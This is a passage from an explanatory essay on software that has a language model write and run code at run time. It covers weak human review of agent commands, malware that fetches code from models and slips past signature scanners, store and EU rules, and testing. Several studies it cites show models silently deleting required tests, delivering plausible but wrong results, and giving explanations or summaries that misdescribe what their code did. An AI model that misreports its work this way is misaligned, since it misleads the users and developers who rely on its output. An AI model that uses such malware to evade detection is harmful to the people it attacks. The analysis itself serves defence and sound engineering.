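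The arithmetic depends on two minutes of a person's attention being useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on this. Claude Code is an agent that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. In its manual mode, it displays a request and waits for the user's approval before running a command.

Users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so this alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described to them as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared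 early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more requests.

The testers in the study worked in an artificial environment and had none of their own files to lose, which may have made them less careful. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automatic classifier, so it had a reason to emphasise how poorly people did. Still, only about one tester in seven noticed a command that was meant to be obviously dangerous, and a swapped column in a thirty-line program would probably be harder to notice.

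These rates make reading look even less worthwhile in the earlier example. If one in a thousand of the million programs is dangerous, readers who catch 13.6% would stop 136 of the 1,000 dangerous ones, and readers who catch 5% would stop 50. Either group would need about 33,000 hours.

Many users have stopped looking at individual commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had a standing approval for some shell commands. Some of these approvals cover anything that starts the Python interpreter, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing every command. A user with such a rule has approved Python programs that the model hasn't written yet. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with all permission checks switched off.

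Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Some of the rejected plans must come from users who wanted something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger. But the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a proposal they can judge against their own intentions. An app could make use of this by showing its user five converted rows from the broker's file, even if the user never looked at the parser.

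### What developers can still review

The usual controls still apply to everything that ships with the application. The harness is ordinary code, and in the trades app it is short. A reviewer can see where it runs the generated string, how long it lets the program run and what it checks before it shows the table. Two hours spent reviewing these parts still cover a million runs.

Prompt templates are also fixed text, so a team can review changes to them as it would review changes to code. A reviewer can usually work out the effect of a changed line of Python by reading it, but a new sentence in a prompt may alter many programs in ways that show up only when the model writes them.

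The descriptions of the available functions need as much care as the prompt, since two of the three models in Rai's tests did much worse without notes on return formats. The list of functions also affects safety. If the harness includes a function that deletes records, a reviewer should assume that some generated program will eventually call it.

Developers can record the model version and keep using it for as long as the provider offers it. They can instead request a name that always points to the newest release. This saves maintenance, but a different model may be writing the programs next week without a new release of the app. Nobody can predict which programs a model will write by reading its weights, the numbers that determine its output. With a fixed version, developers at least know which model their tests apply to.

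Permissions are the most valuable thing to review because they apply to every program. They include the files the program can open, the network addresses it can reach and the rights of its database account. Rempe recommends treating the model as an untrusted adviser and leaving identity checks, access rights and the decision to execute to the fixed part of the system. Developers can then inspect the code that handles these controls before release. These controls can limit the damage from a bad German parser, though they won't make the parser correct.

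### Malware that requests its code from a model

Del Vecchio and colleagues see an advantage in having no fixed program to inspect. Attackers often find weaknesses in a shipped program by taking it apart or feeding it unusual inputs until it fails. If the code changes from one request to the next, a weakness in one version may be absent from another. They planned to test this idea on an open-source project with known vulnerabilities, but they report no such test in their paper. The advantage would be small for mistakes that a model makes repeatedly, and attackers can still study the harness.

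With malware, the roles are reversed, because the attacker supplies the software and the defender wants to take it apart. Antivirus scanners traditionally look for signatures, which here means byte patterns from known malware and is unrelated to code signing. A program that gets its harmful instructions from a language model while it runs doesn't contain them when the scanner examines it.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the first malware the group had found that used a language model while running. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used one family, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine to collect documents and system information. The program requested short commands from a publicly available model and ran whatever it returned. A second family, PROMPTFLUX, was apparently meant to rewrite itself regularly, but it was unfinished and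 its self-update function was switched off. GTIG classed a third, the ransomware PROMPTLOCK, as a proof of concept.

Such malware still has a fixed part, like the harness of the trades app. To get code from a commercial model, it needs an access key and a prompt, and attackers have usually written both into the program. *LABScon25 Replay*, by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, explains how their team at SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, looked for these keys and prompts in a year of files on VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files. The team found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys.

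A key by itself is weak evidence of malice. Most of the samples were harmless programs with leaked keys, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. The SentinelLABS team therefore also searched for prompts and used a language model to judge whether they were malicious. This search led them to MalTerminal, possibly the earliest malware of this kind. The Hacker News (2025) points out that nobody has shown that an attacker ever used it, and it may have been a demonstration or a tool for testing defences. Keys also give defenders a way to intervene, because the malware can't get any more code from the model once the provider revokes its key.

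In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described HONESTCUE, malware that prompts a model to write a small program that downloads and starts another file. HONESTCUE compiles the answer in memory, so no copy of the payload reaches the disk. The group considers the prompt unlikely to look malicious out of context, since plenty of legitimate software downloads and runs files. The harm depends on which file the program fetches. HONESTCUE was probably still an experiment by one person or a small group, but anyone reviewing an honest application's prompts faces the same difficulty, because a prompt can look reasonable and still lead to a program that does harm with a particular input.

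Defenders can also watch what a program does, whatever its text looks like. Roedig, Murphy and Ryan studied malicious shell scripts, which attackers often use against routers and cameras. Versions rewritten with AI could escape static analysis, but they still behaved largely the same when run, so detection based on behaviour held up better.

Unit 42 reaches a similar conclusion from 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only twelve had appeared on customers' computers, and the company's existing tools detected all twelve. This is good evidence that AI-related malware was less common in practice than public collections suggest, but weaker evidence about code that a model writes at run time. The data from customers' computers end in June 2025, the month Google's researchers identified PROMPTSTEAL, and Unit 42 does not describe any of the twelve as calling a model while running. Some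 of them had only AI branding or arrived alongside AI-themed lures.

The threat may have grown since then. In May, a later edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models. But that description covers many uses of AI and isn't a count of malware that generates code as it runs.

Unlike inspection before release, monitoring behaviour can detect a harmful program only after it has started to act. A defender may still have time to stop malware that is copying thousands of documents, but if the first statement of a generated program sends a payment, the payment may go through before anyone can stop it.

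## How do release rules and product law treat a program that did not exist at release?

App-store rules and product laws are mostly written for software that a developer finishes, hands over and changes only by releasing a new version. They therefore apply to something fixed, such as the files sent to a store or the product placed on the market. At release, the developer of the trades app has the harness but none of the parsers, so the harness has to satisfy the rules by itself.

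### Apple's rule on executed code

Under guideline 2.5.2 of Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, an app for iPhones or Apple's other devices should be self-contained in its bundle, the package of files that the developer submits. It may not download, install or "execute code which introduces or changes features or functionality of the app". Apple revised the guidelines in June and October 2026, but neither MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026), which covers the June revision, nor Rijo's *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (2026), which covers the October one, lists a change to 2.5.2.

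If a model on the phone writes the parser, the app downloads nothing, but it still executes new code. The parser's status then depends on whether it "introduces or changes" a feature, and the wording allows either answer. The developer can argue that it doesn't, because the app already offered to import brokers' files when Apple reviewed it. A reviewer could reply that support for a new broker is a feature, since the app couldn't read that broker's file before.

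The Developer Program License Agreement, the contract between Apple and its developers, is less strict. An app may not download executable code, but it may download interpreted code if that code does not give the app features inconsistent with its advertised purpose, bypass the operating system's security features or create a store for other apps. A Python parser that turns a broker's file into a table seems to meet all three conditions. But the developer has to comply with both documents, and code can change an app's functionality without changing its primary purpose.

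Both documents make an exception for apps that teach programming, provided that users can view and edit all the source code the app supplies. The trades app wouldn't qualify by adding a button that displays the parser, because it doesn't teach programming. Distributing it outside Apple's store in the EU or Japan wouldn't help either, since 2.5.2 also applies to notarization, the check Apple performs on apps distributed that way. A website would avoid the guidelines, and Apple suggests the web to developers whose ideas don't fit the store.

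### What Apple enforced in 2026

So far the public disputes have concerned "vibe coding" apps, in which a user describes an app in ordinary language and a model writes it. MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026), drawing on reporting by The Information, reports that Apple held up updates to two of them, Replit and Vibecode. Replit displayed generated apps in a web view inside its own app, and expected approval if it opened them in an external browser instead. Apple's reviewers reportedly wanted Vibecode to stop generating software for Apple devices. Apple told MacRumors that it has no rule specifically against vibe coding, and cited guideline 2.5.2 and the licence agreement.

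Tsai (2026), in *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store*, quotes a report that the co-founder of a third app, Anything, had submitted an update with a browser preview. Apple blocked the update and removed the app on 26 March, citing guideline 2.5.2. News Anyway's *Vibe Coding is Dead* (2026) reports that the app returned on 3 April, but it is a poor source because its own text contradicts its headline about a purge of 10,000 apps.

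Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, disputed that his app downloads new code after approval and, according to iClarified's *Replit CEO Says Apple's App Store Block Justification Is a 'Total Lie'* (2026), was prepared to argue the point in court. About two weeks later, Replit published its first update in four months. AppleInsider's *Apple's treatment of AI coding apps could be shifting with Replit update* (2026) notes that neither company said whether the preview had changed, so other developers can't tell from the approval which design Apple accepts.

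Commentators have speculated about Apple's motive. The Decoder's *Apple reportedly blocks vibe-coding apps from publishing updates* treats the blocks as a move against potential competition to Apple's ecosystem. Tsai asks why Apple stopped only the updates if the apps had broken a long-standing rule from the start, and he cites a report that a similar app, Vercel's v0, didn't face the same limits. Whatever the motive, an earlier approval doesn't prove that an app complies with the rules. The app Anything entered the store without trouble in November, but Apple was blocking its updates by December.

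These disputes, and Apple's statements about them, don't settle the status of the trades app. Replit, Vibecode and Anything generate software for people to use as apps, but the trades app uses its parser internally and shows only a table. The safest design is probably to run the parser on the developer's server and send only the finished rows to the phone. The app then doesn't download or run the parser, but the user's trades leave the phone, and the licence agreement requires the user's consent to that kind of data collection.

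The developer should also tell Apple about the parsers, because the guidelines forbid hidden or undocumented features and require specific notes for the reviewer on new ones. In October Apple added guideline 2.5.19, which, as Rijo reports, restates the ban on apps that behave one way during review and another after approval. Apple's main example is an app that reveals a function for making fake nude images only once it is in the store. The trades app has no such hidden function, and the developer can help the reviewer confirm this by including a file with an unfamiliar layout, so the reviewer can watch the app generate a parser for it.

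### Google Play's exception for interpreters

Google's *Device and Network Abuse* policy depends more on the format of the code. An Android app may not download executable code, such as compiled dex files, from anywhere except Google Play. The ban doesn't cover code that runs in an interpreter or virtual machine with indirect access to Android's functions. So a parser written in Python can fall outside the ban, but the same parser would break it if it were compiled on a server and downloaded as native code.

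Interpreted code that an app loads at run time still "must not allow potential violations of Google Play policies". Because of the word "potential", it is not enough that the app hasn't broken a policy so far. The developer needs a reason to think that no parser the model might write could, for example, upload the user's contacts. That reason has to come from the fixed part of the app, such as an interpreter with no network connection and no access to the contacts. This reading is an inference, since the policy doesn't mention code written by a model.

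An app that generates web pages needs more care than one that generates parsers. An app violates Google's policy if it loads untrusted web content in a web view with an added JavaScript interface, which lets the page call the app's own functions. The policy doesn't specify whether a page written by the app's own model counts as untrusted, so a cautious developer would assume it does.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

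The EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in 2024 to set security requirements for software and connected devices on its market. The Act applies to a "product with digital elements" when a manufacturer places it on the market. A commercial, downloadable version of the trades app would be such a product. The product would include any server processing that the developer designed and the app needs to work. A service that people use only through a website generally falls outside the Act.

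Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act has no provision on programs that a product generates during use, so anyone applying it to the parser has to reason from its general definitions.

The developer can keep the required component inventory with little difficulty if the parsers run with a fixed set of packages. The software bill of materials must cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, and the developer can list the parsers' packages along with the harness's.

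Manufacturers must also fix vulnerabilities without delay, for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. If the model often writes parsers that treat a table cell as a file path and open whatever file it names, the developer can't patch parsers that the app has already discarded or hasn't generated yet. But the developer can release a harness that gives every parser access to only the uploaded file, which covers the flaw however the model writes it. Reporting is harder because, if attackers used the flaw and the app kept no copy of the parser, the developer may not be able to work out what happened, let alone within a day.

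The least certain question is whether a generated parser is a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change, made after the product is on the market, that affects its compliance with the security requirements or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. A substantially modified product needs a new assessment. If every parser counted, the developer would have to repeat the assessment for every file, which the legislators can hardly have intended. A more plausible reading is that generating parsers is part of how the assessed product works, if the original risk assessment covered it.

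That argument weakens as the harness becomes more general. An app that will write any program its user asks for has no narrow purpose to assess, and one of those programs may do something the manufacturer never considered. A change of model could also invalidate the old risk assessment, so if the app always uses the provider's newest model, the developer would need to check at each change whether the assessment still holds.

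### Logging under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act suits runtime code generation better, because it concerns what happens while a system operates. It requires that a high-risk AI system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify when the system may present a risk and monitor it after sale. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

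These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

A developer can build logging into the harness before release, even though the parser doesn't exist yet. Article 12 doesn't specify whether the log must contain the text of a generated program. But an entry such as "parser ran, 412 rows" would do little to serve the Article's purpose, because an investigator couldn't tell from it why row 413 is missing. Keeping the program as well would be safer.

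The trades app is not high-risk, since the Act's list of high-risk uses does not cover putting a user's own trades in a table. If a lender used the same parser to read applicants' account files and had a model score the applicants, the scoring system would be high-risk, because assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the list. The parser on its own might qualify for an exemption for narrow procedural tasks, and the Act's recitals give turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task. But as part of the scoring system, the parser could change an applicant's score by dropping a row, so the lender would want it in the log.

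### Code review in payment systems

The clearest conflict is in the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which card companies impose by contract on organisations that handle card data. Under requirement 6.2.3 of version 4.0.1, an organisation must review its bespoke and custom software and correct any vulnerabilities before releasing it into production or to customers. If the review is manual, the reviewer must be someone other than the author and must know secure coding, and management must approve the result.

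An accounting app for shops might generate parsers for payment files that contain full card numbers. The standard has no special rule for code that a model writes after release, so the developer could argue that the custom software is the harness, which a colleague reviewed, and that the parser is only its output. But the requirement's stated objective is to prevent attackers from exploiting coding vulnerabilities in custom software, and a badly written parser can expose card numbers however it is classified.

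If the parser does count as custom software, an automatic check before each run might pass as the review, because the standard doesn't require a person to do it. Requirement 6.5.1 is harder to meet, because changes to production systems need documented approval from an authorised person and a test of their effect on security, and nobody can approve a separate change for each uploaded file. The organisation could seek one approval for the process of generating parsers, but an assessor would have to accept that the process, rather than each parser, is the change.

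PCI DSS also has a "customized approach", which lets an organisation meet a requirement's objective with its own control. The organisation must document the control, analyse the risk and let an assessor test it. A strict sandbox might qualify. A simpler option would be for the harness to replace the card numbers with meaningless tokens before passing the file to the parser, which needs the amounts and dates but probably not the card numbers.

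### What the trades app's developer would need to show

A parser that swaps quantity and price would probably break none of these rules. They require evidence about security, disclosure and records, and nearly all of that evidence can exist before the first user uploads a file.

| Rule | Fixed thing it attaches to | Would the developer meet it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's guideline 2.5.2 | The submitted bundle | Uncertain if the parser runs on the phone, probably if it runs on a server | Notes for the reviewer, a sample file, a description of where the parser runs |
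| Google's rule on downloaded code | The app and its interpreter | Probably | Interpreter settings, the functions a parser can call, a test in which network access fails |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The product placed on the market | Probably, if the purpose stays narrow | A risk assessment that covers generated code, a bill of materials, a procedure for updates and reports |
| AI Act, Article 12 | The AI system over its lifetime | Does not apply | A short explanation of why the app is not high-risk |
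| PCI DSS 6.2.3 and 6.5.1 | Custom software before release, and changes to production systems | Does not apply without card data | A check that rejects files containing card numbers |

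## How can an application be tested if each run may execute a different program?

A parser can comply with store rules and product laws and still make mistakes, so the developers of the trades app also have to test for them. An ordinary test runs a program on an input whose correct output is already known. The developers can test a parser that the model writes for them, but the model will probably write a different one for the user.

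They can still test the process that produces the parsers. For a given model m, prompt template t and file x, every possible program c has some probability P(c | m, t, x) of being the one the harness runs. The developers are therefore testing a probability distribution over programs, and they want to know how often it leads to a wrong table:

failure rate = Σₓ D(x) · Σ_c P(c | m, t, x) · w(c, x)

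Here D(x) is the share of uploads that look like x, and w(c, x) is 1 if program c gives a wrong table for file x and 0 if the table is right. Suppose 90% of uploads come from one broker and 10% from another, and the model writes a wrong parser 1% of the time for the first broker's files and 20% of the time for the second's. The failure rate is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 2.9%. Developers can't list every parser a model might write, so in practice they generate many and count the wrong ones.

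### What happens to ordinary tests

Unit tests, which check one function on fixed inputs, still work for the harness. The developers can replace the model with a stand-in that always returns the same program, for example one that loops forever, and check that the time limit stops it. With the real model, a test can pass one day and fail the next although nobody has changed anything. Some teams rerun a failed test and accept the build if it passes once. With three attempts allowed, a prompt that produces a wrong parser half the time would pass 87.5% of the time.

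Test coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, becomes misleading. A few tests can execute all ten lines of the harness, but the resulting 100% coverage gives no information about the parsers. The developers can measure coverage for a generated parser, but the figure applies only to that parser.

A regression test should reveal whether a change has broken something that used to work. One newly failing test is enough to show this for shipped code, but not for generated parsers. The old prompt might give 97 correct tables out of 100 and the new one 94, and a gap that small often arises by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 3% to 6%, at the usual 5% significance level, the developers would need roughly 750 runs with each prompt.

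Finding the cause of a fault is harder too. A developer normally repeats the failing run and changes one thing at a time. But if a user reports a wrong table, the model may write a correct parser when the same file is uploaded again. A mistake that occurs in 2% of the parsers for that file takes 50 attempts on average to reappear. Deleting a suspicious sentence from the prompt doesn't isolate the cause either, because the deletion can change the probability of every program. If the app has kept the original parser, the developer can debug it like any other code.

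### How much generated programs vary

Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, gave ChatGPT each of 829 programming problems five times and asked for a program each time. They ran each problem's five programs on the same tests and counted the problems where no test gave the same output from all five. They repeated the experiment at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model samples tokens, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so many developers expected identical programs.

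| Problem set | No test with the same output from all five, default temperature | The same, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming competitions) | 75.8% | 43.6% |
| APPS (mostly interview questions) | 51.0% | 27.4% |
| HumanEval (small functions) | 47.6% | 18.3% |

At the default temperature, 39.6% of the HumanEval problems had one program that passed every test and another that passed none. The measure in the table is strict, because a single program that crashes on every test reduces agreement to zero. On average, two programs for the same HumanEval problem gave the same output on 67% of the tests. The results are also dated, since they come mainly from GPT-3.5.

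Ouyang and colleagues had only competing guesses about why programs still differed at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a fuller explanation. A computer rounds as it adds, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model provider processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chips add numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

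Thinking Machines sent an open Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company changed the model's calculations to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with such calculations and 26 seconds without them.

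Later models also vary, but by very different amounts. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) had four models look for the faulty lines in Java programs, 13 times per program at temperature 0. The answers differed in 42 to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the set of programs. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the same code every time, while Mistral Medium wrote 50 different texts in 50 runs.

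Programs with different text can behave the same way. All 50 of Mistral's Python programs passed their tests, although the model had written those tests itself. When the task was in Rust and the prompt included the tests, only 31 of 50 programs compiled. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote six different versions in ten runs of the Rust task, and all of them passed. Developers therefore learn little about the failure rate by comparing the programs' text and need to compare what the programs return.

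Averages can hide variation too. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran the same task three times on GPT-5, which doesn't let users set the temperature. The success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid results changed between runs for ten of the 43 requirements. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found much more variation in an agent that uses GPT-5 to operate a computer. The agent solved about 78% of its tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. For about 42% of the tasks, then, a single test run could have succeeded or failed.

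*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines a score for consistency across runs. A task that succeeds with frequency p scores (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A task that always fails also scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. The paper reports that across 15 models released over two years, reliability, which includes consistency, improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more.

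### Why identical output would not be enough

If the provider fixed the order of the additions, the same prompt would always give the same parser. The developers could then reproduce a failure, which would make debugging much easier. But a file from a new broker would still change the prompt and get a parser that nobody has tested. Even two files from the same broker contain different trades, so their prompts would differ too. A faulty parser would also repeat its mistakes every time somebody uploaded the same file.

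Small changes to a prompt may affect results more than they should. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with two system prompts that differed only in the name they gave the agent. The estimated chance that at least one of five programs passed its tests was 98.8% with one name and 79.3% with the other. The experiment had only ten tasks, so two tasks that failed every time would account for the whole gap. This is weak evidence about the effect of names, but it is a good reason to test the exact prompt that the app will use.

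The trades app's developers also have to rerun their tests whenever the provider replaces the model, because an update could change behavior that the harness relies on. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* describes how successive Claude models handled 28 tests that the prompt told them to keep in a Rust program. Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 wrote working code but left out all the tests, while Opus 4.6 kept them. In Python, Haiku 3 kept such tests, Haiku 3.5 deleted them and Haiku 4.5 kept them again.

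### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose the developers collect 300 brokers' files, have the model write a parser for each and find that every table is correct. If the true failure rate is f, the probability that all 300 tables are correct is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when f is 0.99%, so the developers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n runs without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

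With an upper bound of 1% on the error rate, a million requests could still produce 10,000 wrong tables. Suppose the model always misreads files from one broker, and those files make up 1% of uploads. A random sample of 300 uploads has about a 5% chance of containing none of them. In that case, all the tests would pass, and every customer of that broker would get a wrong table after release.

Larger samples lower the bound slowly. To bring it down to one in a million, the developers would need about three million runs without a failure, which would take almost six months at five seconds per run, one after another. One failure in the original 300 runs would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%, and if the developers then rewrote the prompt, they would have to start counting again.

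The calculation requires 300 independent runs. Generating thirty parsers for each of ten files also makes 300 runs, but they reveal a lot about those ten files and little about other files. Running 300 unit tests on a single parser is worse, because it tests only one program from the distribution. Jiang and colleagues show how large this error can be with pass@k, a common formula for estimating the chance that at least one of k generated programs is correct. In their example, one program passes four of its ten tests. Entering those tests into the formula as though they were ten separate programs gives an estimated 97.6% chance of success in five attempts, even though the only program failed. In a small trial with real software projects, an agent's changes passed 80% of the tests on average but fully solved only one task in five.

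The bound also assumes that the test files resemble the live ones. Developers tend to collect files from large brokers, in languages they can read, while users may upload exports they have edited in a spreadsheet. D(x) in the formula for the failure rate then differs between testing and live use. Rabanser and colleagues check a related weakness by reordering the fields in an agent's data or changing its date formats, then comparing the success rates before and after. The trades app's developers could do the same with their 300 files, though they can only make changes they have thought of.

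### When a program runs cleanly and gives the wrong answer

A clean run in the calculation above means a correct table. It is much easier to observe that a parser didn't crash, and the two can come apart with something as simple as a date. Suppose a user in Europe uploads a file from an American broker with a trade dated 03/04/2026, which means 4 March. The model assumes that the day comes first and writes:

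```
from datetime import datetime
traded = datetime.strptime("03/04/2026", "%d/%m/%Y")
```

Python returns 3 April without an error. The date is valid and in the right column, but it moves the trade from the first quarter to the second.

If the file had also contained 03/25/2026, the same parser would have crashed because there is no month 25, and the harness would have sent the error back to the model. The mistake therefore causes no error only if every trade took place on one of the first twelve days of a month, which is most likely for users with few trades. If trades fall evenly over the year, it happens for 39% of files with one date, 6% of files with three and 1% of files with five.

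A careful-looking parser can make this worse. If it tries the day-first format and switches to month-first only when that fails, it reads 03/25/2026 correctly but still turns 4 March into 3 April. No row causes an error, even in a file with thousands of trades. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes a similar case. A model's code used a guessed column name, "age", when the real name was "AGE_YRS". The code checked whether the column existed before using it, so instead of crashing it returned an average age of 0.0. The model identified this result as impossible and fixed the code, but it might have accepted a wrong average that was plausible, such as 41.

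Silent errors are common when models analyse data. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited DS-STAR, an agent that writes and checks its own analysis code, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. It delivered substantive results for 970 tasks, and 405 of those results (41.8%) looked normal but were wrong. The largest group, 17.6% of delivered results, used the wrong data or the wrong part of it. Another 12.4% transformed the data wrongly. In one of these, the agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side, but it paired every entry in one with every entry in the other and returned a neat table of 25 rows.

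These numbers show that an agent can check its work repeatedly and still deliver many wrong answers. Crashes and missing results made up a much smaller part of the agent's failures. The numbers don't predict how often the trades app will fail, because many of the tasks involved several steps and many files, the agent ran on a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Yan and colleagues were comparing it with a system of their own.

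Similar failures occur in other fields. *DataSage* (2025) reports an agent that joined sales figures to a marketing campaign when one table stored dates as text and the other as date objects. The join matched nothing, and the agent concluded that the campaign had no impact. In the astrophysics tasks of *Plausible but Wrong* (2026), an agent without background information on the field failed mostly by writing valid code that gave plausible but wrong results. Its score rose from 0.15 to 0.85 when it received that information. For the trades app, the broker's country would be useful background because it usually determines the order of day and month.

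Asking the model to explain its program is a weak safeguard. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of a query that includes trial accounts when, according to the explanation, it excludes them. Having a model summarise the table for the user adds another risk. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which draws on 22 incidents in a working agent system, calls a failure "fail-plausible" when an internal error enters the model's context and the model turns it into a coherent false account.

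### Checking an answer without knowing it

Every test needs an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is correct. For shipped code, the oracle is usually an expected result that a developer wrote down. No such result exists when a model writes a parser for a user's file at run time, because a harness that already had the expected table wouldn't need the parser.

One way around this is to have the model write tests as well as the program. *Example*, a tutorial for Guidance, a library that controls model output, runs the generated program on the examples in a function's description and has the model rewrite a failing program up to three times. The model also invented further tests, some of which may be wrong, as the tutorial acknowledges. The original examples are an independent check because a person supplied them, but a broker's file comes with no such examples. If the model assumes that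 the day comes first, its test will expect 3 April, just as its program does.

Developers can instead check properties that any correct table must have. The simplest checks are type checks, which confirm that the date column contains dates and the price column contains numbers. They catch a parser that returns "12,50" as text, but not one that reads 4 March as 3 April, because both are valid dates.

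An output contract adds conditions that the harness checks on every run, such as that no trade is dated in the future and that there are as many trades as data rows in the file. It works best if it compares the table with something outside the file. The harness could look up each share's price range on the stated day and reject any price outside it, with some allowance for currencies and share splits. This would catch most swaps of quantity and price and many wrong dates. It would catch 3 April 2026 for certain, since the New York and London exchanges were closed that day for Good Friday. But checking that quantity times price equals the total can't reveal a swap, because the product is the same either way.

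A contract turns some silent errors into errors that the harness can send back to the model. Suppose 5% of parsers are wrong, and the contract rejects 80% of the wrong ones and no correct ones. If the harness keeps generating until a parser passes, about 1% of the delivered tables will still contain silent errors.

Yan and colleagues' system, RADAR, applies checks like these during an analysis. It won't combine two tables of several rows unless the agent specifies how the rows correspond, so it would have prevented the 25-row ranking. It also blocks a search for "United States" in a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada", provided it has already listed every value in the column. RADAR had 289 silent errors on the same 1,054 tasks, compared with DS-STAR's 405. With its checks, feedback and automatic repairs switched off, RADAR had 377, which is a better baseline for measuring what they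 contribute. A mechanical check can find a badly joined table more easily than a misunderstanding of the question. Wrong transformations fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered results, but wrong choices of data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%.

In property-based testing, developers state a rule that should hold for all inputs, and a tool generates many inputs to look for an exception. For the trades app, the tool could invent a list of trades, write it to a file with random column names, separators and date order, and have the model produce a parser. The parser should return exactly the original trades. These tests have a perfect oracle because the tool knows the answer, and they can easily supply the 300 runs. They measure, before release, how often the model makes a mistake with invented layouts, but they don't check the parser that a particular user gets.

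Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. If the harness deletes one row from the user's file and runs the same parser again, the table should lose only that trade. This takes milliseconds and needs no expected result. It can expose a parser that always skips the last line, but not one that wrongly reads the day first in every date. The developers can also reorder the columns and have the model write a new parser for the changed file. The two tables should match, and a difference shows that the model was guessing what the columns contained from their positions. This requires a second generation, so it is better suited to testing before release than to checking every upload.

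| Method | When it runs | Catches swapped day and month? | Catches swapped quantity and price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type check | Every upload | No | Rarely |
| Contract with market prices | Every upload | Often | Usually |
| Property-based test with invented files | Before release | Shows how often it happens | Shows how often it happens |
| Metamorphic test, one row deleted | Every upload | No | No |

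### Letting three programs vote

The harness could also have the model write three parsers and use the table that at least two of them return. If each parser is independently wrong with probability p, at least two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which is 0.725% for p = 5%. In a million requests, at most 7,250 majorities would be wrong, compared with 50,000 wrong tables from single parsers. The real number would be lower, because two wrong parsers often return different tables and so form no majority.

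Independence is a strong assumption when all three programs come from the same model and prompt. Suppose that 4% of files contain something the model always misreads, and that independent mistakes on the other files bring the total error rate to 5%. Voting removes nearly all the independent mistakes but none of the shared ones, so the error rate falls only to about 4.03%. Even after generating three programs for each file, the app would deliver more than 40,000 wrong tables in a million.

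The results for the computer-use agent suggest that failures cluster on particular tasks. The agent solved 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be 14%, and practically no task would be solved ten times in a row. In fact, about 36% were. Some tasks are much harder than others, and on the 22% where all ten attempts failed, no vote could have picked a right result. Ouyang and colleagues saw something similar on CodeContests, where the five programs for a problem often had equally poor pass rates.

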